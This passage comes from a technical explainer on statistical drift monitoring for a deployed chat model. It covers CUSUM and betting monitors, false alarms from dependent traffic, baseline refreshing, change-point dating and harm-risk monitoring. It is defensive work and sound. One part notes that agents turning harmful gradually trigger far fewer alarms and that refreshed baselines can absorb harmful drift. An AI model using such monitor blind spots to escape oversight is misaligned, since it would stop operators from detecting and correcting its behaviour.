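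The scores also become more spread out, as in the example of the Claude bugs. A variance CUSUM would detect the change after about 1,430 requests, and a CUSUM for both mean and variance after about 970, so it can be worth testing the spread even of a single probe score.

### Distances between activations

Saeed and colleagues monitored language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to sort news stories by topic. They averaged the final-layer activations over the tokens of each request, excluding the options, and calculated the distance from each average to the nearest vectors in a baseline sample. They used a CUSUM to test for an increase in this distance. They also used a chi-squared test to compare how often the model chose each label in a window of 50 requests with how often it normally did.

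Each stream had 200 normal items followed by 200 from a changed source. The table gives the share of changes detected with the Qwen3-0.6B model and, in brackets, the average detection delay in items.

| Change | Distance between activations | Frequencies of labels |
|---|---|---|
| New subject area | 97% (12) | 97% (10) |
| Many requests that fit none of the usual options | 98% (7) | 94% (10) |
| Different mix of correct labels | 0% | 95% (37) |
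| Altered list of options | 1% (90) | 70% (96) |

Both tests had a false-alarm rate of 6% on new streams without a change, compared with a target of 5%. With the larger Qwen3-4B model, the rate was 5% for the distance test and 10% for the label test.

The distance test misses a changed mix of labels because each request still resembles earlier ones. A sports story is just as close to the sports stories in the baseline when most other requests are also about sport. But such a change would probably move the average activation and, if one topic dominated, also reduce the spread. Saeed and colleagues did not test the mean or covariance of the activations directly, so the activations may have contained information about the change that was lost when they reduced each vector to a distance.

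### Has anyone tested for a change in the spread of activations?

There appears to be no published sequential test for a change in covariance, or in mean and covariance together, on the internal activations of a language model. The nearest attempt is in a footnote by Itkin, and it uses the 33 token features instead of activations. Hallucinated tokens differ from others mainly in the spread of these features, since the shift in their averages accounts for a KL divergence of only 0.40, compared with 3.5 in total. Itkin therefore built a CUSUM from the part of the Gaussian log-likelihood ratio that depends on the change in covariance,

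½xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x,

where x is the feature vector and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices for normal and hallucinated tokens.

At an ARL of 100 tokens, this CUSUM caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the gradient-boosted trees (95% confidence interval 3 to 10 points), with a similar delay. The gain appeared only for answers from models with open weights. A CUSUM that used only the part of the ratio that depends on the means did worse than the trees, so Itkin attributes the gain to the covariance. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the means and covariances changed together and the formula above can also respond to a shift in the mean.

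Itkin also applied a multivariate test for a shift in the mean to the 64 internal values of the recurrent network. These activations belong to the monitoring network, not the language model. The test took 18.1 tokens to detect the onsets it caught, compared with 11.5 for the CUSUM on the network's output. A sum of squares over 64 values fluctuates so much that it needs a higher threshold.

Of the tests run on language-model activations, Leong's second monitor has the best chance of detecting a change in spread. It calculates the MMD between recent and baseline activations from the second-to-last layer of each classifier, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD can in principle detect any change in distribution, and the monitor detected the change in all 120 streams. But these were the same easy changes, which can affect the mean and spread together. Leong also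 tested only complete windows of 100 prompts from after the change, so every detection delay was exactly 100 prompts. Leong set the threshold by shuffling baseline data for a single window, which does not control false alarms in a continuing stream.

*The Geometric Canary* (2026) compares the geometry of activations between versions of a model. Across 23 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, its stability measure, Shesha, showed nearly twice as much change on average as CKA, an established measure of similarity between sets of activations. Compressing the weights to eight bits changed Shesha by 0.74%, and compressing to four bits changed it by 3.6%. A sequential test could use such a measure, but comparing two versions does not show how long a monitor would take to detect a change in live traffic.

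*Zero-Direction Probing* (2025) proposes detecting one kind of change in spread by looking for activity in directions where a model's activations were previously zero. The paper is entirely theoretical. Its method compares the original and changed models on the same inputs, and it would be harder to use on live traffic. A baseline of 1,000 vectors with 3,584 coordinates has no activity in at least 2,584 directions because there are too few vectors. New requests would probably produce activity in some of those directions even if the model had not changed.

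An operator could test a spread monitor by artificially changing recorded activations. Multiplying each vector's difference from the baseline mean by 1.05 raises every variance by about 10% and leaves the mean unchanged. To change only the correlations, the operator could shuffle one coordinate's values among the requests. That coordinate keeps the same values overall but loses almost all its correlation with the others.

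## How dependence and changing traffic raise the false-alarm rate

The usual false-alarm guarantees assume that requests are independent, that normal traffic always has the same distribution, and that the baseline describes that distribution accurately. A deployed chat model rarely satisfies any of these assumptions, and each violation tends to cause extra false alarms.

### Requests that resemble one another

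The turns of a conversation resemble each other because they share a user and a topic. Suppose each standardized value of a feature equals 0.3 times the previous one plus independent noise, which is called a first-order autoregression. Neighboring values then have a correlation of 0.3, values two turns apart have a correlation of 0.09, and so on. The long-run variance is 1 + 2(0.3 + 0.09 + …) ≈ 1.86 times the ordinary variance.

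If nothing has changed, a running sum that falls by an average of *a* per request and has long-run variance *v* reaches a height *h* with probability of about exp(−2*ah*/*v*). The mean CUSUM built for a shift of 0.5 adds 0.5*x* − 0.125 at each request, so *a* is 0.125. For independent requests, *v* is 0.25 and the probability is about e^(−*h*). For the autoregression, *v* is 1.86 times as large, so the probability rises to about e^(−*h*/1.86). To leading order, this reduces an ARL of 300,000 to 300,000^(1/1.86), or about 900. An approximation that includes the constant factors gives about 4,000. Either way, the operator gets at least two false alarms a day instead of one a month.

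Dependence affects the variance CUSUM less if the data are normal, because the squares of neighboring values then have a correlation of only 0.09. By the same leading-order approximation, its ARL falls to about 37,000. In real traffic, however, unusual requests may come in clusters, for example when one user pastes in several long documents. The squared deviations can then be strongly correlated even if the values themselves are not, so the operator should check both for correlation.

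Checking only the correlation between neighboring requests can miss the dependence. Suppose every conversation has five turns, any two of them have a correlation of 0.3, and a user takes two minutes to reply. About 14 requests from other people arrive between turns, so neighbors in the stream are almost uncorrelated. But the long-run variance includes correlations at every distance, and it is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times the ordinary variance. A better check is to average blocks of 500 requests, multiply the variance of these averages by 500, and compare the result with the ordinary variance. Four weeks of traffic give 560 blocks, enough to estimate the ratio to within about 6%, whereas the 5,000-request baseline gives only ten blocks.

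The operator has several remedies:

- **One value per conversation.** If conversations are independent, ordinary thresholds apply, with the ARL counted in conversations. In the example with five turns, detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 39 conversations, or 195 requests, compared with 101 if all requests were independent. To monitor spread, the operator should average the squared deviations within each conversation, because averaging the values first would hide part of the change.
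- **Block averages.** In the autoregression, averages of ten consecutive requests have a correlation of only 0.035 with their neighbors. The monitor can then react only at the end of a block.
- **A higher threshold.** Multiplying the mean CUSUM's threshold by 1.86 restores the ARL and lengthens the delay from 101 requests to about 187.
- **Prediction errors.** The operator fits an autoregression to the baseline and monitors the difference between each value and its prediction. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) calls this pre-whitening a convention and applies it to data from aluminum smelting. It also takes about 187 requests to detect the shift, because the prediction absorbs 30% of it.

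Self-normalization is a further option for operators who can accept longer delays.

Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, built CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts procedures for an autoregression whose correlation changes. CUSUM was slightly faster, and for a given ARL, one new correlation was hardest to detect. Tian and Safikhani (2024), in *Sequential Change Point Detection in High-dimensional Vector Auto-regressive Models*, extend the idea to many features, each of which may depend on the earlier values of all the others. Their threshold comes from the normal distribution and needs no simulation. For the chat model, even a version that uses only the previous request requires estimating 4,096 coefficients.

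Dependence and changing traffic can also raise the false-alarm rate of betting monitors. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used one to monitor the errors of forecasting models on five real datasets, including electricity use and road traffic. They set a 5% limit on false alarms. On artificial exchangeable data, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data that they had not corrupted, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs. They also tried the Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector with a threshold of 10,000. It raised a median of 320 alarms per run, when fewer than six would be expected without a change.

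Some of those alarms may reflect real changes in the data, but *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that overlap between forecasts can cause nearly as many by itself. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them. In simulations with no change, this overlap raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. On the real data, keeping only every 96th score lowered the share of replays with an alarm from about two thirds to 3% or 4%. A chat model's operator would create the same kind of overlap by feeding a moving average of the latest 100 scores into a CUSUM or a betting test.

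Shin and colleagues' guarantee on the average run length (ARL) still holds for dependent requests if the operator bases the expected value for each request on an accurate prediction from recent requests.

### Traffic that varies by hour and customer

Suppose answers are 0.2 standard deviations longer than average by day and 0.2 shorter by night, and the chat model's half-day baseline covers only daytime. Every night, answers are 0.4 standard deviations shorter than the baseline. A CUSUM built to detect a fall of 0.5 then gains 0.075 per request and raises an alarm after about 170 requests. A baseline that covers the full 24 hours helps, but the CUSUM for a rise would still raise a false alarm about once every 2,000 daytime requests. Alarms that recur at the same hour or on the same weekday are a sign of this problem.

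New customers can change the spread as well as the mean. Suppose programmers get answers that are on average 2 within-group standard deviations longer than other people's, and the launch of a coding feature raises programmers' share of requests from 10% to 30%. The overall variance of answer length rises by 35%, from 1.36 to 1.84 times the variance within each group, even though the model responds to each group as before.

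The simplest remedy is to subtract the baseline mean for the same hour and customer type, then divide by the corresponding standard deviation. This requires a much longer baseline, since collecting 5,000 requests for each hour of the day takes 12 days. Estimating a separate covariance matrix for every hour would take too much data, so standardizing by hour and using one correlation matrix for all hours is more practical. The operator should also set thresholds using the full range of normal traffic, which is how Leong removed most of the false alarms caused by new kinds of harmless prompts.

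A *concurrent control* handles variation that nobody anticipated. The operator keeps an older version of the model running and sends it a random half of the traffic. If new customers change the stream, the change affects both versions and the difference between them stays the same. Detection takes longer, because comparing one request from each version doubles the variance. A shift of 0.5 takes about 400 requests to detect instead of 101. Sending the same prompts to both versions removes more of the noise. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, about 60 prompts are enough, although each one requires two answers. Neither comparison would detect a server fault that affects both versions equally.

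### Adapting to new inputs with WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a betting monitor that tolerates mild changes in a model's inputs but raises an alarm when the inputs change drastically or when the model's errors change for the same inputs. It is designed for models that predict an outcome that later becomes known, such as a patient's medical costs. The monitor scores each observation by the absolute error of the prediction. These errors grow when outcomes scatter more widely around the predictions, so the monitor can respond to a change in spread.

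An ordinary conformal p-value counts all earlier scores equally, whereas WATCH gives more weight to earlier observations whose inputs have become more common. Suppose that errors are always 1 on short questions and 3 on long ones, and that the share of long questions rises from 20% to 80%. Without weights, the p-value of a long question is a random number between 0 and 0.2, because only 20% of the earlier scores are as high. Most new p-values are then small, so a bet on small p-values makes money. WATCH multiplies the weight of earlier long questions by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and that of short ones by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Long questions now get p-values between 0 and 0.8, and short ones between 0.8 and 1. The p-values as a whole are uniform again, so no bet has an advantage.

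The full method works as follows:

1. Start with ordinary p-values for the prediction errors, and run a second betting monitor that looks only at inputs.
2. When the input monitor crosses its threshold, stop adding to the set of earlier scores and train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Its probabilities give the weights.
3. Update the weights after each observation and bet on the weighted p-values.
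4. After an alarm, check the input monitor. If it has also detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. If it has not, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

If that relation stays the same and the weights are correct, the chance that WATCH ever raises a false alarm is at most the reciprocal of its threshold. A Shiryaev–Roberts version guarantees an ARL instead. The proof also requires *bag sufficiency*, meaning that once the values of past observations are known, their order contains no information about the next one. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition, and the fifth gives a counterexample with three observations. Turns of a conversation violate bag sufficiency because the latest turn helps predict the next more than an earlier one does.

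The software also departs from the theorem after step 2, because all p-values then rely on the same fixed set of earlier scores and are no longer independent. Prinster and colleagues note that the guarantee then requires that set to be large enough to represent the true distribution. Weighting makes this harder to achieve. In the example above, 5,000 weighted baseline requests are only as informative as about 1,540 unweighted ones.

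In tests on medical spending data, a harmless change in the inputs set off the ordinary monitor but not WATCH. In tests on images, WATCH raised an alarm for the most severe change in brightness but not for mild or moderate ones. Whether WATCH avoids false alarms can depend on its classifier. In one simulation, it adapted with a neural network but raised an unnecessary alarm with logistic regression, which could not distinguish the old inputs from the new ones.

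Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and compared WATCH with an earlier method that tracks how often the true outcome falls outside a predicted range. The table shows the average delay in observations:

| Data | WATCH, 1% false-alarm limit | Earlier method, 1% limit | WATCH, ARL of 20,000 | Earlier method, ARL of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
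| Bicycle rentals | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

WATCH detected changes at least three times as fast under the strict limit. With a fixed ARL, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. Ordinary p-values gave almost the same delays, so the speed comes from betting on errors rather than from the weights.

None of these experiments used a language model, and the paper leaves that to future work. The chat model's operator could use features of the prompt as inputs and a grade for the answer as the outcome. The classifier would have to estimate how the distribution of many prompt features has changed, which is harder than estimating the change in the example with two kinds of question.

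An operator who cares only about harm can avoid modeling the inputs. Timans et al., in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations Under Unknown Shift*, use bets to test whether a bounded risk has exceeded its limit, with few assumptions about how the data change. If the limit is 5% wrong answers, new customers cause no alarm as long as the error rate stays below 5%, but a rise from 1% to 4% would also go unnoticed.

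### Refreshing the baseline

Another response to changing traffic is to replace the baseline regularly. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* tests this on five simulated agents that use GPT-4o-mini. The agents question one another and store the answers in memory. Ten of their 50 questions have correct answers that change over time, so the agents' behavior has to change too.

At each step, the method compares the agents' answers with those at other steps and summarizes the group's state as one number. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt first set control limits from steps 100 to 300 and kept them fixed. The group soon drifted outside these limits, causing repeated alarms although nothing was wrong. When they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 steps, the group mostly stayed within them. They also used later steps to calculate each step's number, so a live version would first have to fix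 the scale of measurement.

When a baseline is refreshed, a harmful change can become part of it. The paper proves that 200 steps after a lasting shift in the average, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. The same happens to a CUSUM with a moving baseline, except that it keeps any evidence it accumulated during those 200 steps. The chart also divides by the standard deviation of the latest 200 steps, so a lasting change in spread also becomes part of the baseline. In the simulations, an agent that turned harmful gradually caused far fewer alarms than one that turned harmful abruptly. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift.

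The baseline determines how slow a decline the chat model's operator can detect. Suppose quality falls steadily by one standard deviation over 60 days. If the baseline is the latest 5,000 requests, current quality is only 0.004 standard deviations below it. If the baseline covers four weeks and ends a week ago, the gap reaches 0.35 standard deviations, which a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 can detect. The week's delay also gives the monitor time to detect an abrupt change before the changed data enter the baseline.

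An even slower decline would still escape detection, so the operator should keep the original baseline and compare each new one with it before accepting the replacement. Han and colleagues' forecasting experiments support keeping a fixed reference, because a model that kept adapting absorbed a lasting change within 96 steps, while the original model's errors remained high. Legitimate changes also add to the difference from an old baseline over time, so a person has to judge whether that difference matters.

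### Errors in the baseline

A baseline should cover many days as well as many requests. Suppose a feature's daily average varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. A baseline of 5,000 requests from half a day then has a standard error of 0.052, compared with 0.014 without the daily variation. Spreading the same number of requests over 30 days reduces the standard error to 0.017. Dependence between requests adds to the error, since 5,000 requests from the autoregression give an estimate of the mean only as precise as 2,700 independent ones would.

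A baseline may also contain the fault that the monitor is supposed to detect. In the earlier example based on the Claude bugs, 16% of requests score 2 standard deviations lower than normal. A baseline collected during this fault has a low mean and an inflated variance. Repairing the fault then looks like a change, which a CUSUM for both mean and variance could detect after about 170 requests. If the fault later returned, the data would match the baseline and the monitor would not raise an alarm. To reduce this risk, the operator can search the baseline for changes with an offline test and read a sample of the baseline answers. An offline test cannot find a fault that was present throughout the baseline, but a comparison with an older period might.

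Quantities that are still being learned when monitoring starts can also cause false alarms. In a simulation without drift, Han and colleagues compared versions of their system that kept updating a noise estimate with versions that held it fixed. After a short warm-up, all eleven versions that kept updating it raised alarms in 60 of 60 runs, while the eight that held it fixed raised them in 1 to 3 of 60. Warm-ups of 2,000 or 5,000 steps eliminated the alarms even when the updating continued. The chat model's operator should therefore finish estimating means, variances and projections before starting the monitor.

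A baseline error usually produces an alarm for the same feature, in the same direction, soon after every restart.

### Several monitors at once

If several independent monitors have roughly geometric waiting times, their false-alarm rates add up:

1/ARL of the whole set = 1/ARL₁ + 1/ARL₂ + …

The operator can divide the total false-alarm rate unequally among the monitors. For an overall ARL of 300,000, the monitor for answer quality could have an ARL of 600,000, and the monitors for variance and correlation 1.2 million each. Compared with giving each monitor an ARL of 300,000, this lengthens the detection delay by about 5% for quality and 11% for the other two.

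The formula can fail badly if waiting times are far from geometric, as with the earlier monitor that raises an alarm at either the first request or request 600,000. If one coin toss sets two such monitors to opposite times, one of them always raises an alarm at the first request. E-detectors avoid this problem. Raising an alarm when their average reaches 300,000 guarantees the overall ARL, however the monitors depend on one another.

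An operator who monitors hundreds of customers separately may prefer to limit false reports among the customers flagged as changed. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) does this by running one e-detector per stream and applying a multiple-testing rule to the detectors' values at each moment. Each bet must be fair given the past of all the streams, a condition that can fail if a problem reaches one customer before another.

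### A replay before going live

Before using any of these thresholds, the operator should run the complete monitor on several weeks of normal traffic and count the alarms. Han and Qu recommend reporting these counts for every monitor of this kind, along with a test of the same software on exchangeable data.

Four weeks of the chat model's traffic contain 280,000 requests, so an ARL of 300,000 implies about one false alarm, with a 1.5% chance of four or more. A replay with no alarms rules out only ARLs below about 93,000 at the 95% confidence level, so it doesn't confirm an ARL of 300,000.

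The replay gives more information at lower thresholds because it produces more alarms. At a threshold with an intended ARL of 10,000, it should produce about 28. The operator can also raise the CUSUM's threshold in steps of 1 and see how quickly alarms become rarer. Each step multiplies the ARL by about 2.7 for independent requests that follow the assumed distribution, but by only 1.7 in the autoregression with a correlation of 0.3. Thresholds calculated for independent requests would therefore be far too low at an intended ARL of 300,000, even if they looked safe at 10,000.

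If there are too many alarms, replaying the same requests in a different order helps find the cause:

| Order of requests | Likely cause if there are still too many alarms |
|---|---|
| Shuffled within each hour | Variation between hours or days, or an inaccurate baseline |
| Shuffled across all weeks, including the baseline | Heavy tails, a baseline that is too short, or a software error |

If shuffling within each hour removes the excess alarms, the likely cause is dependence between nearby requests. An engineer should also look at the requests behind each alarm, because weeks that seemed normal may contain a real fault. After adjusting the thresholds, the operator needs to count alarms again on weeks that weren't used to set them.

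## What to do after an alarm

An alarm from the chat model's monitor means recent requests probably differ from the baseline. The operator still has to find out when the change happened, which features it affected, what caused it and whether answers got worse. The operator can date the change and find the affected features from the stored vectors alone, but usually needs someone to grade answers to tell whether they got worse.

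Suppose an update makes half of the chat model's answers one standard deviation longer and the other half one standard deviation shorter. The average length stays the same, but the variance doubles. If the operator runs a variance CUSUM for each of the 64 features, the one for answer length raises an alarm after about 109 requests.

### When the change happened

For a CUSUM, the estimated change point is the last request at which the sum was zero. For a monitor that compares two parts of a window, it is the split with the largest statistic. Either estimate can be wrong by many requests. The CUSUM estimate is too early if the sum was already above zero by chance when the change came, and too late if the sum fell back to zero afterward.

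Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, show how to compute a set of plausible dates for the change after an alarm from any detector. To compare two candidate dates, the method compares how probable the requests between them are under the old and new distributions, since the dates differ only in how they classify those requests. It rejects a date when the likelihood ratio against it reaches 2/(αr), where 1 − α is the intended coverage and r is the chance that the detector would have reached that date without a false alarm. Simulating unchanged data gives an estimate of r.

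If the alarm is real, the set contains the true date of the change with probability at least 1 − α. Saha and Ramdas prove that no set of past dates can have guaranteed coverage over all alarms when the ARL is finite, because after a false alarm no past date is correct.

In the simulations, the mean shifted by one standard deviation after about 500 observations. A CUSUM took 13.2 observations on average to detect the shift, and the 90% set contained 12.2 dates on average. The set included the true date in 94% of runs. When only a range for each mean was known, the average size of the set grew to 23.8 dates.

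A short calculation gives these sizes for other changes. With α = 10% and r near 1, the method rejects a date when the ratio reaches 20, which has a natural logarithm of about 3. A shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to this logarithm per request on average, so about six requests on each side of the true date remain plausible. For the doubled variance, about 50 requests remain in total, or seven minutes of traffic, which is precise enough to compare with a log of software updates. For a mean shift of 0.1, about 1,200 requests remain, or three hours. Waiting for more data hardly helps, because only requests near the change distinguish neighboring dates.

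*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that does not require knowing the distribution before or after the change. If a candidate date for the change is too early, the requests after it include both pre-change and post-change ones, and a bet on their conformal p-values tends to make money. If the date is too late, the requests before it are mixed in the same way, so the method also bets backward in time. It keeps the dates for which neither bet makes enough money to rule them out.

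In one experiment, a stream of handwritten digits switched from 3s to 7s at image 400, and the 90% set ran from image 395 to image 400. When the share of 7s instead rose from 20% to 80%, the set ran from 396 to 407. For the chat model's change, the operator should rank squared deviations instead of lengths. Bets on high or low ranks of length would gain nothing, because a new answer is longer than an old one half the time.

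Requests before the earliest date in the set are probably normal, and requests after the latest date can form a new baseline if the operator accepts the change. In a test that switched from white wines to red at bottle 400, the first 386 bottles were certified as white using a one-sided 90% set.

The paper also proves that the average size of the set stays bounded for late changes, but the constants are too large to be useful. Even if the scores separate old and new data perfectly, a change after a month would require a detection delay of more than 100,000 requests. The experiments are better evidence that the sets are small. Both methods assume an abrupt change, but a decline over several weeks has no single date to find.

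### Which features changed

With 64 features, some differences will be large by chance, so an operator who picks the features with the largest differences may include some that haven't changed. Bastian and colleagues describe a monitor that builds a set of changed features and limits such errors. For each feature and each candidate date, the monitor compares the average since that date with the baseline average. It adds the feature to the set when the weighted difference exceeds a threshold, and never removes it.

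The threshold is the 95th percentile of the largest value over all features and times in simulated normal data. With a long enough baseline, the chance that the set ever includes an unchanged feature is at most about 5%. This holds however many other features change, because the threshold is set for the case where all 64 are unchanged. The proof assumes independent observations with light tails.

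The simulations measured detection rather than the accuracy of the set. With 100 baseline observations and 100 to 1,600 features, the false-alarm rate was between 1.9% and 5.1% for a target of 5%. The next table compares the monitor with Gösmann's for 100 features and 400 monitored observations:

| Change | Bastian and colleagues | Gösmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts by 1.125 after 300 observations | 76% detected | 23% detected |
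| 50 features shift by 0.375 after 200 observations | 53% detected | 66% detected |
| One feature shifts by 2 after 300 observations | Average delay 28.6 | Average delay 62.8 |

Bastian and colleagues also applied both methods to air pollution data from 69 to 78 Californian measuring stations in each of three years. The methods classified 91% to 100% of the stations the same way, as changed or unchanged. This is some evidence that the sets are stable, although nobody knows which stations truly changed.

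A dense change, which affects many features, can leave the set of features identified as changed empty at first. If all 64 features shift by 0.2, the sum of squares detects the change after about 25 requests, long before there is convincing evidence that any single feature has shifted. The operator then has to collect more data before identifying specific features.

The method tests only means, so the operator would have to give it squared deviations and products of pairs of features to detect changes in variances and correlations. This raises the number of coordinates from 64 to 2,144, but it raises the threshold by at most about 30%, because the threshold grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of coordinates. Squares and products of normal values have tails too heavy for the proof, but clipping them solves this problem.

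For a saved record, Bastian and colleagues give a second method that returns an interval for when each feature changed. It compares neighboring blocks of data, starting with short blocks to keep the intervals as narrow as possible. With a long enough record, the chance that any reported interval contains no change is at most about 5%. An update is a likely cause if all the intervals overlap, but a gradual change in the users is more plausible if the features changed on different days. The paper does not test these intervals in simulations.

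### Telling mean, variance and correlation apart

Some monitors give a hint about the kind of change. The eight-CUSUM chart shows its direction, and the concept bettor produces a candidate description of it. In general, though, the operator has to compare old and new data directly. Requests that arrive after the alarm are best for this comparison, because those that triggered it are partly unusual by chance. For the chat model, collecting 1,000 new requests takes 2.4 hours.

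The operator should check for changes in the means before changes in the variances, because a shift in the mean also increases squared deviations from the baseline mean. For the same reason, the operator should calculate the variance of each group of requests around that group's own mean.

Here are invented results for answer length after the update. Before the update, answer length and the number of cited sources each had a variance of 1, and their correlation was 0.5.

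| Quantity | Baseline | 1,000 new requests | Largest difference likely by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Variance of length | 1 | 1.96 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with sources | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Covariance with sources | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The last column assumes normal data and allows for 64 means, 64 variances and 2,016 pairs of features. For a feature with the heavy tails of the t distribution used earlier, the limit for the variance would be about 0.33.

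The mean has not changed, but the variance of length has almost doubled. The correlation has also fallen by more than chance would explain, but only because the standard deviation of length rose from 1 to 1.4. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the covariance has barely moved. The update therefore changed the spread of length, and the lower correlation is not evidence that the model now cites sources differently. The quickest way to see what happened is to read some of the shortest and longest new answers.

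### Telling a changed model from changed users

The operator can now rerun fixed prompts whose earlier answers were saved. If the variance of answer length has doubled on these prompts too, the cause is the model or its software. With 200 prompts, a doubling would be about five standard errors away from no change.

Sending each prompt several times helps distinguish two kinds of change. If answers to the same prompt now differ more from one another, the model has become more erratic. If those answers are similar but the averages for different prompts have moved apart, the model's responses now depend more on the prompt.

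If the fixed prompts show no change, the update may still affect answers to other kinds of request. To check, the operator can send recent live prompts to the previous version of the model. If its answers vary as much as the current version's, a change in users' prompts caused the alarm.

### Measuring whether the change does harm

Many changes are harmless, such as a new group of users whose questions the model answers equally well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose monitoring the *risk*, the average of a bounded loss. The loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. Their method has three steps:

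1. From labeled data collected before deployment, calculate an upper bound on the normal risk.
2. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began. This bound must hold at all times simultaneously, so that repeated checks are safe.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

The operator divides the permitted false-alarm probability between the two bounds. If the average risk never exceeds the normal risk by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the total permitted probability. With independent observations, this guarantee holds even if the data keep changing.

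Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion they applied that was consistently harmful, although people would probably find it the least troublesome. On another image dataset, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused an alarm.

Averaging the risk since the start makes late changes slow to detect. If 5% of the chat model's answers are wrong for a month and 15% are wrong afterward, the average does not reach 10% until another month has passed. So when a change-point alarm occurs, the operator should start a risk monitor that uses only the requests after the alarm. A risk monitor can also be designed to detect the change itself. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* describes one that detects larger rises in risk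 sooner on average.

#### Predicted errors instead of labels

Labels often arrive late or not at all. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict from each input how large the deployed model's error will be. These predictions are too inaccurate to average, so they use them only to separate large errors from small ones. They use labeled data to choose a cutoff on the predicted error that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false detections below 20% of the cases it selects. The monitor then tracks the share of new inputs whose predicted error is above the cutoff.

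This method limits false alarms only if inputs with small errors but high predictions do not become more common after deployment. In the experiments, the condition held for about half of the shifts. When it failed, the increase was often less than one percentage point.

Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts on average, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the averaging monitor detected 1%.

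For the chat model, the method would help only with changes in the users. The error predictor takes only the prompt as input, so if an update makes the model answer the same prompts worse, the predicted errors stay the same.

#### A few labels combined with predictions

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. Suppose an automatic grader marks 12% of a day's answers as wrong. On a random sample that people also checked, the grader marks 13% as wrong and people mark 9%. The grader therefore overstates the error rate by about 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. Corrected estimates are right on average however poor the grader is, so the limit on false alarms requires no assumption about the grader's quality. A poor grader only makes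 the estimates noisier, and the method uses past data to decide how much weight to give the grader.

In a test on a language model that answers questions, the questions became harder from step 200 on. Each step supplied one human label and 15 automatic ones. The average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. A monitor that used only the human labels raised an alarm around step 530, and one that used both kinds raised it around step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the automatic grader, the alarm came at step 450 on average, which shortened the delay after step 280 by about a third compared with human labels alone.

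Detection can be very slow when there are few human labels. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates 100 automatically graded conversations a week, 20 of which people also review. The hallucination rate starts at 28%, begins to rise after week 15, and passes the permitted 30% in week 18. The monitor that combines the automatic grades with the human reviews raised its alarm in week 38, when the true rate had reached 55%, even though its settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm. Checking a new confidence interval every week instead gave a false alarm in week 10, before the rate had begun to rise.

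### How a wider spread can increase failures

A rise in spread can do harm even if average quality stays the same, because serious failures lie in the tail of the distribution. Suppose the chat model's quality scores are normally distributed, and an answer is a serious failure if it scores more than 3 of the original standard deviations below average. At 10,000 requests a day, there are about 14 serious failures a day. If the standard deviation rises by 20% and the average stays the same, there are about 62. Answers more than 4 of the original standard deviations below average become almost 14 times as common, rising from about one every three days to about four a day.

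A monitor that used the average score as its loss would miss this change, because better answers offset the worse ones. The loss should instead be 1 for a serious failure and 0 otherwise. Such failures are rare, so a CUSUM on their frequency would need about 2,700 graded answers to detect the increase, which takes two weeks if people grade 200 answers a day. A variance CUSUM on automatic scores for every request would need about 330 requests, or 48 minutes. The variance test can give an early warning, and human grades can then show whether failures have increased.

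Amoukou and colleagues' experiments suggest that such changes are common. When they used the true errors on their 7,273 artificial shifts, a test for an increase in the average error classified 1,218 shifts as harmful, while a test for an increase in the share of large errors classified 2,971 that way. The test of the average may have missed small increases, which could explain part of the difference.

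A wider spread can also be harmless, for example if an update only makes some good answers better. After an alarm on the variance of a quality score, the operator should therefore compare the number of very low scores with the baseline and have people grade a sample of the answers that received them.
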